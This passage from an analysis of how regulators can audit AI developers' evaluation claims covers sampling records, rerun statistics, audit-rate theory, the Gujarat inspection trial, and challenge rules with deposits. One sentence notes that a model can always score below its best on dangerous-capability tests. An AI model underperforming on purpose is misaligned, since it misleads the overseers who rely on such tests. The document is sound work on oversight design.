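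The right value of *a* depends on how far the developer would have to move the score. Suppose the developer claims a success rate below 20% over 2,000 attempts, but the model really succeeded in 500 of them, or 25%. The developer has to relabel at least 101 successes as failures, which is about 5% of all records, and a random sample of 59 would probably catch at least one. The auditor can use a smaller sample by drawing only from the attempts recorded as failures, because a developer who wants a low score has no reason to relabel failures as successes. In this example, 6.3% of the 1,601 recorded failures are false, so a sample of about 47 is enough. A reported score just below the threshold is harder to check, since the developer may have needed to change only a handful of records.

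The developer must commit to the complete set of records before the auditor draws the sample, for example by publishing the set's fingerprint. Otherwise the developer can repair the chosen records before the auditor reads them. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the altered records it reads, an alteration rate of 2% is effectively 1.6%, and the auditor must sample 186 records instead of 149 for the same chance of detection. Sampling cannot detect runs that the developer left out of the set.

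Since deterrence depends on the product of *p* and *d*, an auditor can check each report less thoroughly if it checks more of them. At the $450 million penalty, *pd* has to reach 0.1. If a liar would alter 2% of the records, the auditor could read 149 records from about one report in ten, an average of about 16 records per report filed. It could instead read six records from every report. This would expose the liar only 11% of the time, but that is enough to make lying unprofitable, and it requires well under half as much reading.

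Frequent light checks look less attractive when each one has a fixed cost for contracts, access and setup. They also depend heavily on deterrence. If a developer lies anyway, because it misjudged the odds or didn't believe it would be penalized, a six-record check misses the false report 89% of the time, and the decision-maker may approve a dangerous model. Where a wrong approval would be very harmful, it seems better to pay for the larger sample.

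### Why an honest rerun gives a different score

A record either matches the transcript or doesn't, but a rerun is harder to judge because the model's answers vary from run to run. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed about ten times in 100 runs, give or take three. If the developer and the auditor each do 100 runs, their scores will differ by five percentage points or more in nearly 30% of cases, even without fraud.

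Statisticians can work out how many runs it takes to tell two success rates apart. For the usual standard, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number on each side is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 5% level means the test wrongly finds a difference in 5% of cases where there is none, and 80% power means it finds a real difference of this size in 80% of cases. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 runs on each side, while telling 10% from 20% takes fewer than 200. If the developer has done enough runs to make the error in its own figure negligible, the auditor needs only about 320 to tell 10% from 15%. The formula assumes the runs are independent, so it somewhat overestimates the runs needed when both sides use the same tasks, because the differences between tasks then cancel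 out.

Doing 680 runs would cost about $1,250 at the price of Kapoor and Stroebl's agent tests, a little under $2 a run, and about $28,000 at *AutoformBench*'s $41 a run. An auditor with a copy of the model can sometimes avoid the statistics by using Karvonen and colleagues' token-by-token comparison, but must still check how the developer scored the attempts.

The 80% power of this test is one way to arrive at the *d* of 0.8 in the worked example. The test's 5% error rate can also hurt honest developers. Suppose the auditor counts only errors in the developer's favour, so that an honest developer fails 2.5% of reruns by chance. If every failure brings the $450 million penalty and the auditor checks one report in eight, the honest developer loses an average of $1.4 million per report. It might reasonably refuse to take part, or publish claims too vague for any rerun to contradict. The auditor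 should therefore follow up a surprising rerun with more runs and a reading of the transcripts, and the penalty should require evidence that chance can't explain.

### Checking flattering claims more often

So far every report has had the same chance of being checked. Auditors can usually do better by checking more often where a lie would gain more. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out the best way to do this in a simple setting. Students mark their own home exam on a scale from 0 to 1, and each wants the highest possible grade. The teacher can call some of them in to retake the exam. The rules must make honesty every student's best choice whatever the others do, must never punish an honest student, and cannot set a grade below −*ξ*, where *ξ* is the largest penalty allowed.

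The teacher picks a cutoff *γ*. A student who reports *γ* or less gets the grade *γ* with no check. The teacher checks a higher report *t* with probability (*t* − *γ*)/(*t* + *ξ*). The student gets −*ξ* if a check finds the report false, and *t* otherwise. At this rate, a liar's average grade is exactly *γ* whatever score they report, and any student can get *γ* without a check. This is the deterrence condition again, with *t* − *γ* as the gain and *γ* + *ξ* as the loss. If the cutoff is 0.5 and a caught liar gets zero, the teacher checks 17% of students who report 0.6 and half of those who report a perfect score. If a caught liar can get −1, the rates fall to 6% and 25%.

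Meir and colleagues prove that for any rule meeting the requirements, some cutoff in this family does at least as well on both the number of checks and the accuracy of the grades, however ability is distributed. They also prove that if the worst possible grade is zero and some students deserve zero, the teacher must either check everyone or give some students more than they deserve. On the distribution of American SAT scores, checking 20% of students would keep the average overgrading below 5%, with no penalty harsher than a zero.

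For AI, the grade could be how widely a developer may release its model. A developer that makes no strong safety claim gets a restricted release without a check, and one that claims its model is safe enough for unrestricted release faces frequent checks. The design is appealing, but even the most dangerous model could get a restricted release unchecked. A teacher can tolerate a few undeserved high grades, but a regulator could accept this design only if a restricted release were safe for any model.

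The theorem also holds only if checks never err. If the retake is noisy, an honest student can score below the reported figure and look like a liar. Meir and colleagues offer an alternative rule that doesn't require the teacher to decide who lied. The teacher checks a student who reports *x* with probability *x*. An unchecked student gets *x* + ¼, and a checked one gets twice the retake score minus ¾. If the student's true average is *t*, the expected grade is ¼ + 2*tx* − *x*², which is highest when *x* equals *t*. Noise in the retake averages out, so honesty remains the best choice. But the expected grade can exceed the true average by as much as ¼, and if ability is evenly spread, the teacher has to check half the class on average. Meir and colleagues do not claim that this is the best possible rule for noisy checks.

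They note that nobody gains by failing a retake on purpose, but this doesn't hold for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a lower score makes a model look safer and a model can always perform below its best.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a large population of people who claim benefits. Each person has a true category and may report a more generous one. The auditor announces a checking rate for each category, pays for each audit, and imposes a penalty at least as large as the benefit on anyone it catches misreporting. Unusually, Das and colleagues assume that when several patterns of reporting are consistent with self-interest, the one that is worst for the auditor will occur.

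In their smallest example, half the people deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2, and a false claim to the higher payment costs 4 if the auditor checks it. Someone in the lower group gets 1 by being honest and an average of 2 − 4*p* by lying, so the threshold is a rate of 25%. Just above it, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, the lower group is indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie, which leaves the auditor with 0.25. There is no best rate, because any rate above 25% could be a little lower. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close to the best payoff as the auditor likes, and show that the auditor can cut the rate in proportion when the penalty rises. In practice, it is safer to add a margin to the calculated minimum, especially as *G* and *d* are guesses.

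Lying is harder to deter when the auditor has a fixed budget than when it pays for each audit. In this example, if the budget covers at most one audit for every four people, everyone may keep lying no matter how the auditor assigns the audits, because each additional liar lowers the other liars' chance of being audited. Evaluation organisations have a fixed number of staff, so if several developers launch at once, the checks on all of them could weaken.

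Das and colleagues also show that the auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of reports before setting its rates, as long as penalties rise no faster than in proportion to payments. Their auditor cannot distinguish between people in the same category, so the theorem has no bearing on whether to use a cheap test or a developer's record to decide whom to check.

Adapting the audit rate to each agent's history does help when the same parties meet repeatedly. Dai and colleagues model a planner who gives one resource per round to one of several competing agents, cannot fine anybody, and initially knows nothing about how much each agent typically values the resource. The planner punishes a liar by treating it worse in later rounds. With a fixed audit rate, the planner can reduce its losses only by auditing proportionally more. With adaptive rates, the total loss stays below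 a fixed limit however long the game lasts, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

That would suit a regulator without the power to fine, but the AI industry may be too small for it. The bound on audits also grows with the cube of the number of agents. With five developers, and assuming the unstated constant is one, the bound exceeds the number of rounds until more than 800 rounds have passed. A handful of developers with a few major releases a year won't reach that number soon. Having few developers is also a problem for Das and colleagues' model, which assumes that no single person affects the overall pattern. The deterrence condition works even for one developer, and an auditor with few developers can still choose at random which of each developer's many claims to check.

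### Keeping to the announced rate

Every rate above depends on a commitment to keep checking, which is hardest to keep when deterrence works, because the checks then find nothing. After two years of clean results, a board or a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for them.

Suppose the auditor decides whether to check each report after it arrives. A check costs $1 million, finding a false report is worth $20 million to the auditor, and *d* is 0.8. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one report in 16 is false. If developers are more honest than that, the auditor stops checking, which gives them a reason to lie. In the only stable outcome, the auditor checks some of the time and about 6% of reports are false.

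Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, asks what contract a principal should write if it knows that it will face this temptation. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. Khalil finds that the principal trades efficiency against noncompliance, so it tolerates some cheating, and that it audits more often than a principal who could commit. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that even very stiff sanctions can't make auditing worthwhile if the agent can easily corrupt the auditor.

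One remedy is to give the decision to someone else. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as under full commitment by handing its tax-audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly visible totals. A government that keeps the authority and promises to hit the same totals does worse. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it can never be sure that an audit would be pointless.

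A regulator of AI developers could use delegation in much the same way. It could set aside the year's money in advance, pay a separate body for each completed check, and publish the number of checks. A public lottery, held after developers file their reports, would select the claims to check. None of this guarantees that a failed check leads to a penalty. A regulator might well hesitate to impose a $450 million penalty on a company that employs thousands of people, and developers would presumably notice that reluctance.

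### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a regulator adds random checks comes from a randomised trial at factories in Gujarat, India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They assigned half of 960 plants to extra inspections from August 2009, according to the paper's 2018 supplement. In the previous year the plants had averaged about 1.2 inspections each, and around 40% had received fewer than the rules prescribed.

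According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, each plant in the treatment group got one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, for an average of about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants got the extra visits. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which reports came from the treatment group, so any difference in the plants' behaviour should reflect the inspections.

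Roughly doubling inspections barely changed compliance. At the end of the study, about 60% of pollution readings met the legal standard in plants that had received neither extra inspections nor a reminder letter. Extra inspections alone raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error almost as large. The letters had no significant effect either. Most of the improvement came from plants that would otherwise have been just above the limit but ended up just below it.

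The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so *L* was large. But it used these powers mainly against the worst polluters. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, explains that an average plant would have escaped punishment even if inspectors had come every day. The extra inspections found many more plants above one or two times the limit, but no more above five or ten times the limit, because the regulator already knew about those plants and visited them often. The supplement's estimates suggest that officials took no further action about 70% of the time, even after a reading of more than five times the limit.

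The deterrence condition therefore needs another term, *s*, for the share of detected violations that the authorities punish. This changes *pd* to *pds*, so doubling *p* does little to deter a plant whose *s* is close to zero. The research team compares the policy to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred, and suggests that the regulator may have seldom used the penalties because they were so harsh. The $450 million penalty may likewise be less efficient than it looks in the table, and a smaller penalty that the regulator actually imposes may deter more.

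Duflo and colleagues then used a statistical model of the regulator's behaviour to compare random inspections with those the regulator chose. When free to choose, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, while it might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The model implies that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The trial did not compare the two directly, so this estimate depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the finding that extra random visits had a weak effect.

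The factor of three is also unlikely to carry over to AI. The Gujarat regulator had years of readings and visits, but its information was still poor because it judged a year's pollution from a few spot checks of about thirty minutes. An auditor facing a new model has less history, though a quick test or a score suspiciously close to a threshold could help it decide which claims to check first. It would probably do best to direct most checks at claims it has reason to doubt and choose the rest at random. The random checks keep developers from learning which claims would otherwise never be checked, and only they can give an unbiased estimate of how many unsuspected claims are false.

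## Full verification when the developer challenges an adverse result

Random checks fall on right and wrong results alike, even though the developer often knows which are wrong. Higher courts use this kind of knowledge by waiting for a losing party to appeal instead of retrying a random sample of cases. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals correct mistakes at little expense because disappointed litigants have information about whether the first court erred, and the higher court hears only the cases they bring.

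A regulator of AI models could similarly decide on the basis of a cheap test and pay for full verification only when the developer challenges the result. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2023), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, prove that under some demanding assumptions, no other rule does better for a yes-or-no decision.

### The rule and its cutoff

The decision-maker must approve or refuse a model. Approval has a net value to society, *t*, which is negative if the model would do more harm than good. The developer knows *t* and wants approval regardless of its value. The decision-maker sees only the result of a cheap test, and a better result is evidence of a higher *t*. It can also carry out full verification, which costs *c* and reveals *t* without error. It can commit to a rule in advance, but it can neither pay nor fine the developer, so its harshest penalty for lying is to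 refuse approval.

Under the best rule, the decision-maker approves the model without verification if the test result is above a cutoff. If the result is below the cutoff, the decision-maker rejects the model unless the developer challenges the result. The decision-maker verifies every challenge and approves the model if verification shows that *t* is greater than *c*.

To find the cutoff, we can consider a test result that both sides know and let the developer report *t*. Each report has some probability of winning approval without verification. If this probability were higher for one report than for another, any developer could get the higher probability by making that report. Nobody would then be tempted to make the other report falsely, so verifying it would waste money. The decision-maker could replace that verification with unverified approval until the two probabilities were equal.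 In the best rule, therefore, every report has the same chance, *χ*, of unverified approval.

With the remaining probability, 1 − *χ*, the decision-maker verifies any report above *c* and refuses the rest. The expected value is

*χ* E[*t*] + (1 − *χ*) E[max(*t* − *c*, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the possible values of *t*, given the test result. This is a straight line in *χ*, so the best choice is either 1, which means approving everyone outright, or 0, which means relying entirely on challenges. Since *t* − max(*t* − *c*, 0) is just the smaller of *t* and *c*, outright approval is at least as good when

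E[min(*t*, *c*)] ≥ 0.

Outright approval saves the cost of a check when the model is worth more than *c*. When the model is worth less than *c*, approval yields *t* instead of nothing, and *t* may be very negative. A better test result raises the average gain from outright approval, so there is a single cutoff.

Suppose that approving a safe model is worth $20 million to society, approving an unsafe one does $100 million of net harm, and full verification costs $5 million. Let *q* be the probability that the model is safe, given its test result. Outright approval is at least as good as the challenge rule when 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) ≥ 0, or when *q* is at least 0.952. The table compares the average value of three rules in millions of dollars.

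| Probability of safety, *q* | Approve outright | Verify everyone | Verify only challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 13 | 13.5 |
| 0.50 | −40 | 5 | 7.5 |

At *q* = 0.9, a decision-maker who cannot verify would approve the model, for an average of $8 million. The challenge rule averages 0.9 × $15 million, or $13.5 million, because it keeps out the unsafe 10% and pays for a check only on the safe 90%. That is only $0.5 million more than verifying everyone, since nine in ten developers challenge anyway. The saving is larger after a bad test result, when fewer developers would gain from a challenge.

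The $20 million does not affect the cutoff, because both rules approve a safe model. If an unsafe model does harm *D* and a safe one is worth more than *c*, the cutoff is *D*/(*D* + *c*). The cutoff rises to 0.9995 when the harm is $10 billion. A cheap test of a dangerous capability is unlikely to justify that much confidence, so for catastrophic risks the rule amounts to refusing by default and paying to verify nearly every safe model.

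Even with a perfect full check, the rule leads to some wrong decisions. In the example, almost 5% of the models approved just above the cutoff are unsafe. Below the cutoff, a harmless niche product worth $3 million is rejected because proving it safe would cost $5 million.

If challenging is free, a developer with an unsafe model neither gains nor loses from a challenge that it is certain to lose. In their 2019 working paper, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle give such developers a reason not to challenge by having the decision-maker approve a tiny random share of the refused models whose developers did not challenge. A developer that expects to lose would rather keep that small chance of approval. A safety regulator could hardly approve failed models at random, but a modest cost of challenging has the same effect. Without that cost, everyone may challenge, and the regulator would then have to verify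 everyone. At *q* = 0.1, verifying everyone loses $3 million on average, whereas the challenge rule gains $1.5 million.

### Publishing the score but not the test

A decision-maker might hope to save money by hiding the test score until the developer has made its report. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle show why with a court example. Half of all defendants are guilty. A pretrial investigation points to guilt for two-thirds of the guilty and to innocence for two-thirds of the innocent. Suppose the judge wants to acquit every innocent defendant and, for illustration, half of the guilty ones. If defendants know what the investigation found, the judge has to try half of those who plead not guilty. If they don't know, the judge can try only defendants with evidence against them, and only three-quarters of those who plead not guilty. Guilty defendants expect the evidence to point to guilt, so the threat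 of trial deters them just as well, and the court holds half as many trials.

Secrecy is no longer useful once the judge can also choose which guilty defendants to acquit. Suppose the judge acquits a quarter of the guilty when the evidence points to guilt and all of them when it points to innocence, which is still half overall. Then the cheaper schedule of trials works even if every defendant knows the evidence. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle prove the same for the best rule in their general model, so the decision-maker gains nothing by keeping the score private. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022) note in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* that the result also covers any scheme for revealing part of the score.

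Two features of the theoretical model make this possible. First, developers are only tempted to make an AI model look better than it is, and those with worse models expect worse scores. The decision-maker should therefore concentrate its checks on bad scores, whether or not it publishes them. Second, the score is only evidence about an AI model and doesn't change the value of approving it, so the decision-maker can be more lenient with good scores and less lenient with bad ones without losing anything.

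The result is surprising because secrecy is very valuable when the decision-maker can use unlimited payments. Crémer and McLean (1988) showed that a seller can then use correlated information to learn what buyers know. For AI, the method would be a bet on the test score. Suppose a safe model gets a good score 80% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, and approval is worth $90 million to the developer. Any developer that claims its model is safe must accept a bet that pays it $40 million after a good score and costs it $160 million after a bad one. With a safe model, the developer breaks even on average. With an unsafe one, it loses an average of $100 million, more than approval is worth. The decision-maker can therefore tell whether the model is safe by whether the developer accepts the bet, without any verification, but only if the developer hasn't seen the score.

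Few companies with a safe model would accept a one-in-five risk of paying $160 million, and a regulator might have no legal power to offer such a bet. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle point to later work by Demougin and Garvie (1991), where limiting the agent's losses weakens this method but still leaves the principal a reason for secrecy. The case for a public score therefore depends on having no payments at all, not just capped ones.

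Secrecy can also be useful if the score itself lowers the value of approving a given model. Suppose a government agency will buy either the developer's model or a rival model, and it privately knows the rival's quality. Similar training methods might make both models good or both bad. A good rival suggests that the developer's model is good too, but it also makes buying the developer's model less worthwhile. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle show that the agency may then do better by keeping the rival's quality secret. An ordinary safety test doesn't have this effect, because its score is only evidence about the model.

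A regulator could publish the score, the scoring method and the general reasons for a refusal, while keeping the test items private for later tests. The developer needs the reasons to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile. In the model, the developer cannot influence the score, and publishing it does not change how scores relate to safety. Publishing the items would change that relation, since developers could train on them. Where the audited party can manipulate the result, even the score may need some protection. Matsuno (2025) finds that a financial auditor can do better by being vague, telling a manager just enough to guide the report without encouraging the manager to inflate it.

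### Discouraging hopeless challenges

Full verification of an AI model can be wrong. Suppose it always passes a safe model but also passes 10% of unsafe ones. If challenges are free, a developer with an unsafe model will then challenge because it might win. Each such challenge costs society an average of $15 million: $5 million for the check plus a one-in-ten chance of $100 million in harm. At *q* = 0.9, the challenge rule yields 13.5 − 0.1 × 15, or $12 million. At *q* = 0.5, it yields 7.5 − 0.5 × 15, which is zero, and after any worse test result the regulator would do better to refuse without hearing challenges.

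A deposit can keep these developers away. The developer pays *F* when it challenges, gets it back if it wins, and forfeits it if it loses. If approval is worth *G* to the developer and it expects to win with probability *m*, a challenge is worth *mG* − (1 − *m*)*F* on average. It therefore challenges only if

*m* > *F* / (*G* + *F*).

With *G* at $90 million and *m* at 0.1, a $10 million deposit gives the challenge an expected value of zero, so any larger deposit deters it. The table shows the chance of winning above which a challenge is profitable, for a large developer and for a smaller one that would gain $10 million from approval.

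| Deposit | Approval worth $90 million | Approval worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 33% |
| $10 million | 10% | 50% |
| $30 million | 25% | 75% |
| $90 million | 50% | 90% |

A nonrefundable fee could also work. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, points out that if wronged parties expect more from an appeal than others do, the court can set a fee that only wronged parties find worth paying. In the AI example, a developer with an unsafe model expects to gain 0.1 × $90 million, or $9 million, from a challenge, so a slightly higher fee would deter it. But developers with safe models would have to pay the fee to challenge a result, whereas with a refundable $10 million deposit, a developer sure to win would lose only the temporary use of the money. Where even a wronged party finds an appeal too expensive, Shavell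 would use a subsidy instead of a fee.

A deposit is a payment, so the theorem on public scores doesn't cover a rule that includes one. Hiding the score might therefore reduce verification costs again, but a developer can't sensibly decide whether to risk $10 million without knowing why it failed.

### Developers that are right but unsure

The analysis so far assumes that every developer knows whether its model is safe. In practice, a developer with a safe model may doubt that it can prove the model is safe, because it doesn't know exactly what the full check will involve. If it thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it will challenge when the deposit is $30 million but not when it is $90 million. A large deposit also favours big companies. A $10 million deposit barely affects a developer that stands to gain $90 million, but it deters one that stands to gain $10 million from challenging unless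 it thinks it will probably win. The smaller developer's deposit should be about $1.1 million, which is enough to deter a challenge with a one-in-ten chance of success. To set deposits this way, the regulator would have to estimate what approval is worth to each applicant, and applicants would have a reason to understate it.

In the example, deterring a challenge costs society $15 million if the model is safe (the model's value less the cost of the check) and saves the same amount if it is unsafe. At *q* = 0.9 there are nine safe models for every unsafe one, so a deposit that deters every developer with an unsafe model does more harm than good if it also deters more than one in nine of those with safe models. At *q* = 0.5, such a deposit can deter nearly all developers with safe models without doing net harm. A sensible regulator would therefore ask for a small deposit after a near miss and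 a larger one after a clear failure.

A cheap preliminary review can help a developer who is unsure whether its challenge would succeed more than a smaller deposit would. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) compares a direct appeal with discretionary review, in which the higher court briefly reviews a case before deciding whether to hear it in full. In the paper's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a review costs $20,000, and reversing a wrong decision is worth $250,000. After the review, the chance of reversal is estimated at either 10% or 90%, and only the cases with a 90% chance are worth hearing. On these figures, an appellant whose initial chance is below about 23% should give up, one whose chance is above about 69% should appeal directly, and anyone in between should ask for a review.

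Shavell would let appellants choose between the two routes, because they know their chances before the court has looked at anything. He finds no legal system that offers both. For an AI model, the quick look might be an auditor checking the transcripts of failed attempts for scoring errors, which would cost a small fraction of the $5 million. The developer would pay the deposit only if it went on to full verification.

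Court appeals suggest that a right to free verification would attract many challenges from developers that are wrong. American courts receive hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and according to Shavell about three-quarters of them fail. Some of these failed appeals are brought because appellants do not pay the court's costs or their opponents', and many of the others presumably because the outcome was uncertain. This failure rate is not a guide to how AI developers would behave under a large deposit, since losing an ordinary appeal costs the appellant relatively little beyond legal fees.

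A developer can benefit from knowing less about its own model. Chen and colleagues ask how much an applicant should know about its own quality if a check can reveal only what the applicant knows. With a single applicant, the information that suits the applicant best is always the worst for the decision-maker. In the example with *q* = 0.9, a developer that knows no more than the cheap test shows wins outright approval every time, because a check has nothing to find. A fully informed developer wins only if its model is safe, which is 90% of the time. If full verification can discover what the developer didn't know, the decision-maker would rather verify everyone, at an average cost of $13 million, and the advantage disappears. But auditors can't count on discovering everything, so a regulator has good reason to require some minimum internal testing before a developer applies.

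### Verifying challenges that are probably justified

If the deposit works perfectly, only developers with safe models challenge adverse results. The regulator is then tempted to approve these models without verification and save $5 million each time. Once developers expect this, those with unsafe models will challenge too. In the example, a check is worth its cost to the regulator only if at least 5% of challengers have unsafe models, or slightly more if the check misses some unsafe models.

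Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, argued against Shavell that a rational judge who knew that only wronged parties appeal would treat the appeal itself as proof of error, and then everyone would appeal. Shavell had proposed that procedural rules forbid judges to draw this inference, but Schwartz argued that judges would have no reason to obey. Shavell replied that the civil procedure teachers he had asked thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for a decision.

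Schwartz is right about the incentive, but professional norms and legal duties restrain judges, and they could restrain a regulator. A duty to verify every challenged result is also easier to enforce than a promised rate of random checks. Outsiders need a long record to tell whether an auditor checks one report in eight, but they can see a breach if even one challenge leads to approval without verification. The regulator would still need money set aside for the checks, because it can't predict how many developers will challenge results in a given year.

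### Release in degrees

An approval can allow different levels of access to a model, since a developer might want to offer it to a hundred researchers, to paying companies, or to the general public. *Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies this kind of choice when a better-informed agent wants to go further than the principal would like. In one of its examples, a division manager knows what a project is worth but always wants a somewhat larger budget than headquarters would choose.

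When verification is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The manager can spend any amount up to a limit without a check. A manager who needs much more can request an audit, and headquarters then sets the budget it would have chosen if it had known the facts. Governments use similar rules for public debt. Since 2010, Germany's fiscal rule has allowed larger deficits, with parliament's approval, for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes the same structure in world trade rules, where a government can set any tariff below an agreed cap but has to verify its circumstances to exceed it.

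For AI, the threshold would be the widest release a developer can make without full verification, and the escape clause would be the developer's right to request a wider release and prove that the model is safe enough. Raising the threshold reduces what the regulator spends on checks but increases the harm an unsafe model can do without being checked. Meir and colleagues' rule for home exams also lets anyone claim up to a certain level without a check, but the teacher checks higher claims at random, whereas an escape clause leads to a check every time.

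In their 2016 working paper, Halac and Yared show that auditing every agent is never optimal, however cheap an audit is. But if no form of release is acceptable for the most dangerous AI model, the threshold has to be zero, so every developer needs verification before releasing anything.

When audits are more expensive, the best rule may be to audit only agents who make middling requests and leave the largest requests unchecked. This can work because the agent wants somewhat more than the principal does, but not as much as possible. A manager with a middling project, for example, might not want a budget large enough to escape the audit. The rule saves on audits, but the principal has to tolerate overspending on the largest requests and commit to budgets that it would later prefer to change. If it can't make that commitment, the ordinary escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

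A regulator probably shouldn't adopt the more unusual rule for AI releases. A developer that expects to earn more from every additional customer would ask for the widest release and avoid the check. In Halac and Yared's benchmark for an agent with such an extreme bias, the ordinary escape clause is better at any audit cost. Their main results assume that an audit never errs, so an escape clause in practice would need a deposit or some other cost, for the same reasons that a challenge to a refusal does.

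### Favourable results that nobody disputes

Developers have reason to challenge a result that wrongly makes their model look dangerous, but not one that wrongly makes it look safe. This is the main weakness of the challenge rule, because a wrong approval does five times as much harm in the example as a wrong refusal. If 100 models each have a 96% chance of being safe, the rule approves them all, including about four unsafe ones. Under Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's rule, the regulator accepts these errors because verifying all 100 models would cost $500 million and prevent about $400 million in harm. This comparison holds only if *q* is right. If the cheap test is easier to fool than the regulator believes, more of the approved models are unsafe, and no challenge will reveal the problem.

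A right to challenge only refusals may also bias the first decision toward approval. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal improves decisions because adjudicators want to avoid one. An official who wants to avoid the embarrassment of a challenge therefore has a reason to approve doubtful cases. Giving someone the right to challenge approvals would partly offset this bias.

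The developer's own employees know most about a model's faults, but they risk their careers and usually gain nothing by speaking up. They should not have to put down a $10 million deposit to do so. They are closer to the wronged party in Shavell's analysis for whom an appeal costs too much, so a regulator should make it easier for them to complain by offering a confidential channel, legal protection and perhaps a reward. Someone independent should still screen their complaints, since an employee can be mistaken or bear a grudge.

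Rival developers have the technical skill to find a fault and the money for a deposit, but they also have a motive to delay a competitor with a baseless challenge. If a month's delay to the competitor's launch is worth $20 million to a rival, it will forfeit a $10 million deposit to cause that delay. To deter a challenge that is certain to fail, the deposit has to exceed the value of the delay. The regulator could instead let the release go ahead during the check, but then any unsafe model would be in use while the auditor worked, and nobody can recall model weights once the developer has published them.

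Outside evaluators and civil-society groups have less to gain from delay. Evaluators may already have tested the model, although those that depend on the developer for access may hesitate to dispute the developer's favourable results. Customers and insurers have a financial stake in avoiding harm, but they usually learn about a fault only after release. Any of these parties would need enough information to suspect a problem, which is another reason to publish scores and methods. They would also need a short period to act between provisional approval and release.

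A challenge to an approval can justify full verification without proving that the model is unsafe. In the example, full verification is worth its $5 million cost whenever the chance of $100 million in harm is above 5%. If the cheap test put that chance at 4%, a modest but credible warning is enough to justify full verification. The regulator could therefore require little evidence for a challenge and use a quick preliminary review to dismiss baseless complaints. It would still need random checks of approvals that nobody has reason to suspect.

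## Letting the evaluator and the developer check each other's reports

An outside evaluator that has run its own tests may know that a developer's claim of safety is false. If the developer knows it too, only the regulator does not. The regulator could then try to learn the truth by having one of them report and letting the other challenge the report, with a penalty for whichever turns out to be wrong.

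Suppose again that approval is worth $90 million to the developer, and that full verification costs $5 million and reveals the truth. The regulator announces three stages:

1. The developer reports "safe" or "unsafe". If it reports "unsafe", the regulator refuses the model and the procedure ends.
2. If the developer reports "safe", the evaluator either accepts the report, in which case the regulator approves the model, or challenges it.
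3. A challenge triggers full verification. If the model is unsafe, the regulator refuses it and fines the developer $50 million, of which $5 million pays for the check and $10 million goes to the evaluator. If the model is safe, the regulator approves it and the evaluator pays $15 million, which covers the check and compensates the developer for the delay.

Economists solve such a game by starting from the last move. Suppose both parties know that the model is unsafe and the developer has reported "safe". A challenge earns the evaluator $10 million and silence earns it nothing, so it challenges. The developer foresees the $50 million fine and reports "unsafe" instead. If the model is safe, a challenge would cost the evaluator $15 million, so it keeps quiet and the developer gets its approval. The regulator makes the right decision every time and never pays for a check. Random checks and a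 developer's right to challenge a refusal do worse, because both lead to actual verifications even when everyone is honest.

### Moore and Repullo's version without an inspector

*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) showed that a designer can often get truthful reports even when no outsider could ever establish the truth. In that case, the last stage of the procedure has to give one party a choice that it would make differently depending on the facts.

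*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the method with a buyer and a seller who both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer. A court can't verify the value, but the contract should make the buyer pay it. The buyer pays 14 after declaring "high", or 10 after declaring "low" unless the seller challenges. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the 6 and the buyer's fine. If the buyer declines, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

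A buyer who lied about a good worth 14 will accept the offer, because buying is worth 8 and the coin toss is worth only 7 on average. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging, instead of 10 by keeping quiet. The liar ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas an honest buyer pays 14 for something worth 14 and gets zero. If the good is worth 10, the buyer prefers the coin toss, worth 5, to a purchase worth 4. A false challenge would leave the seller with −4, so the seller doesn't make one.

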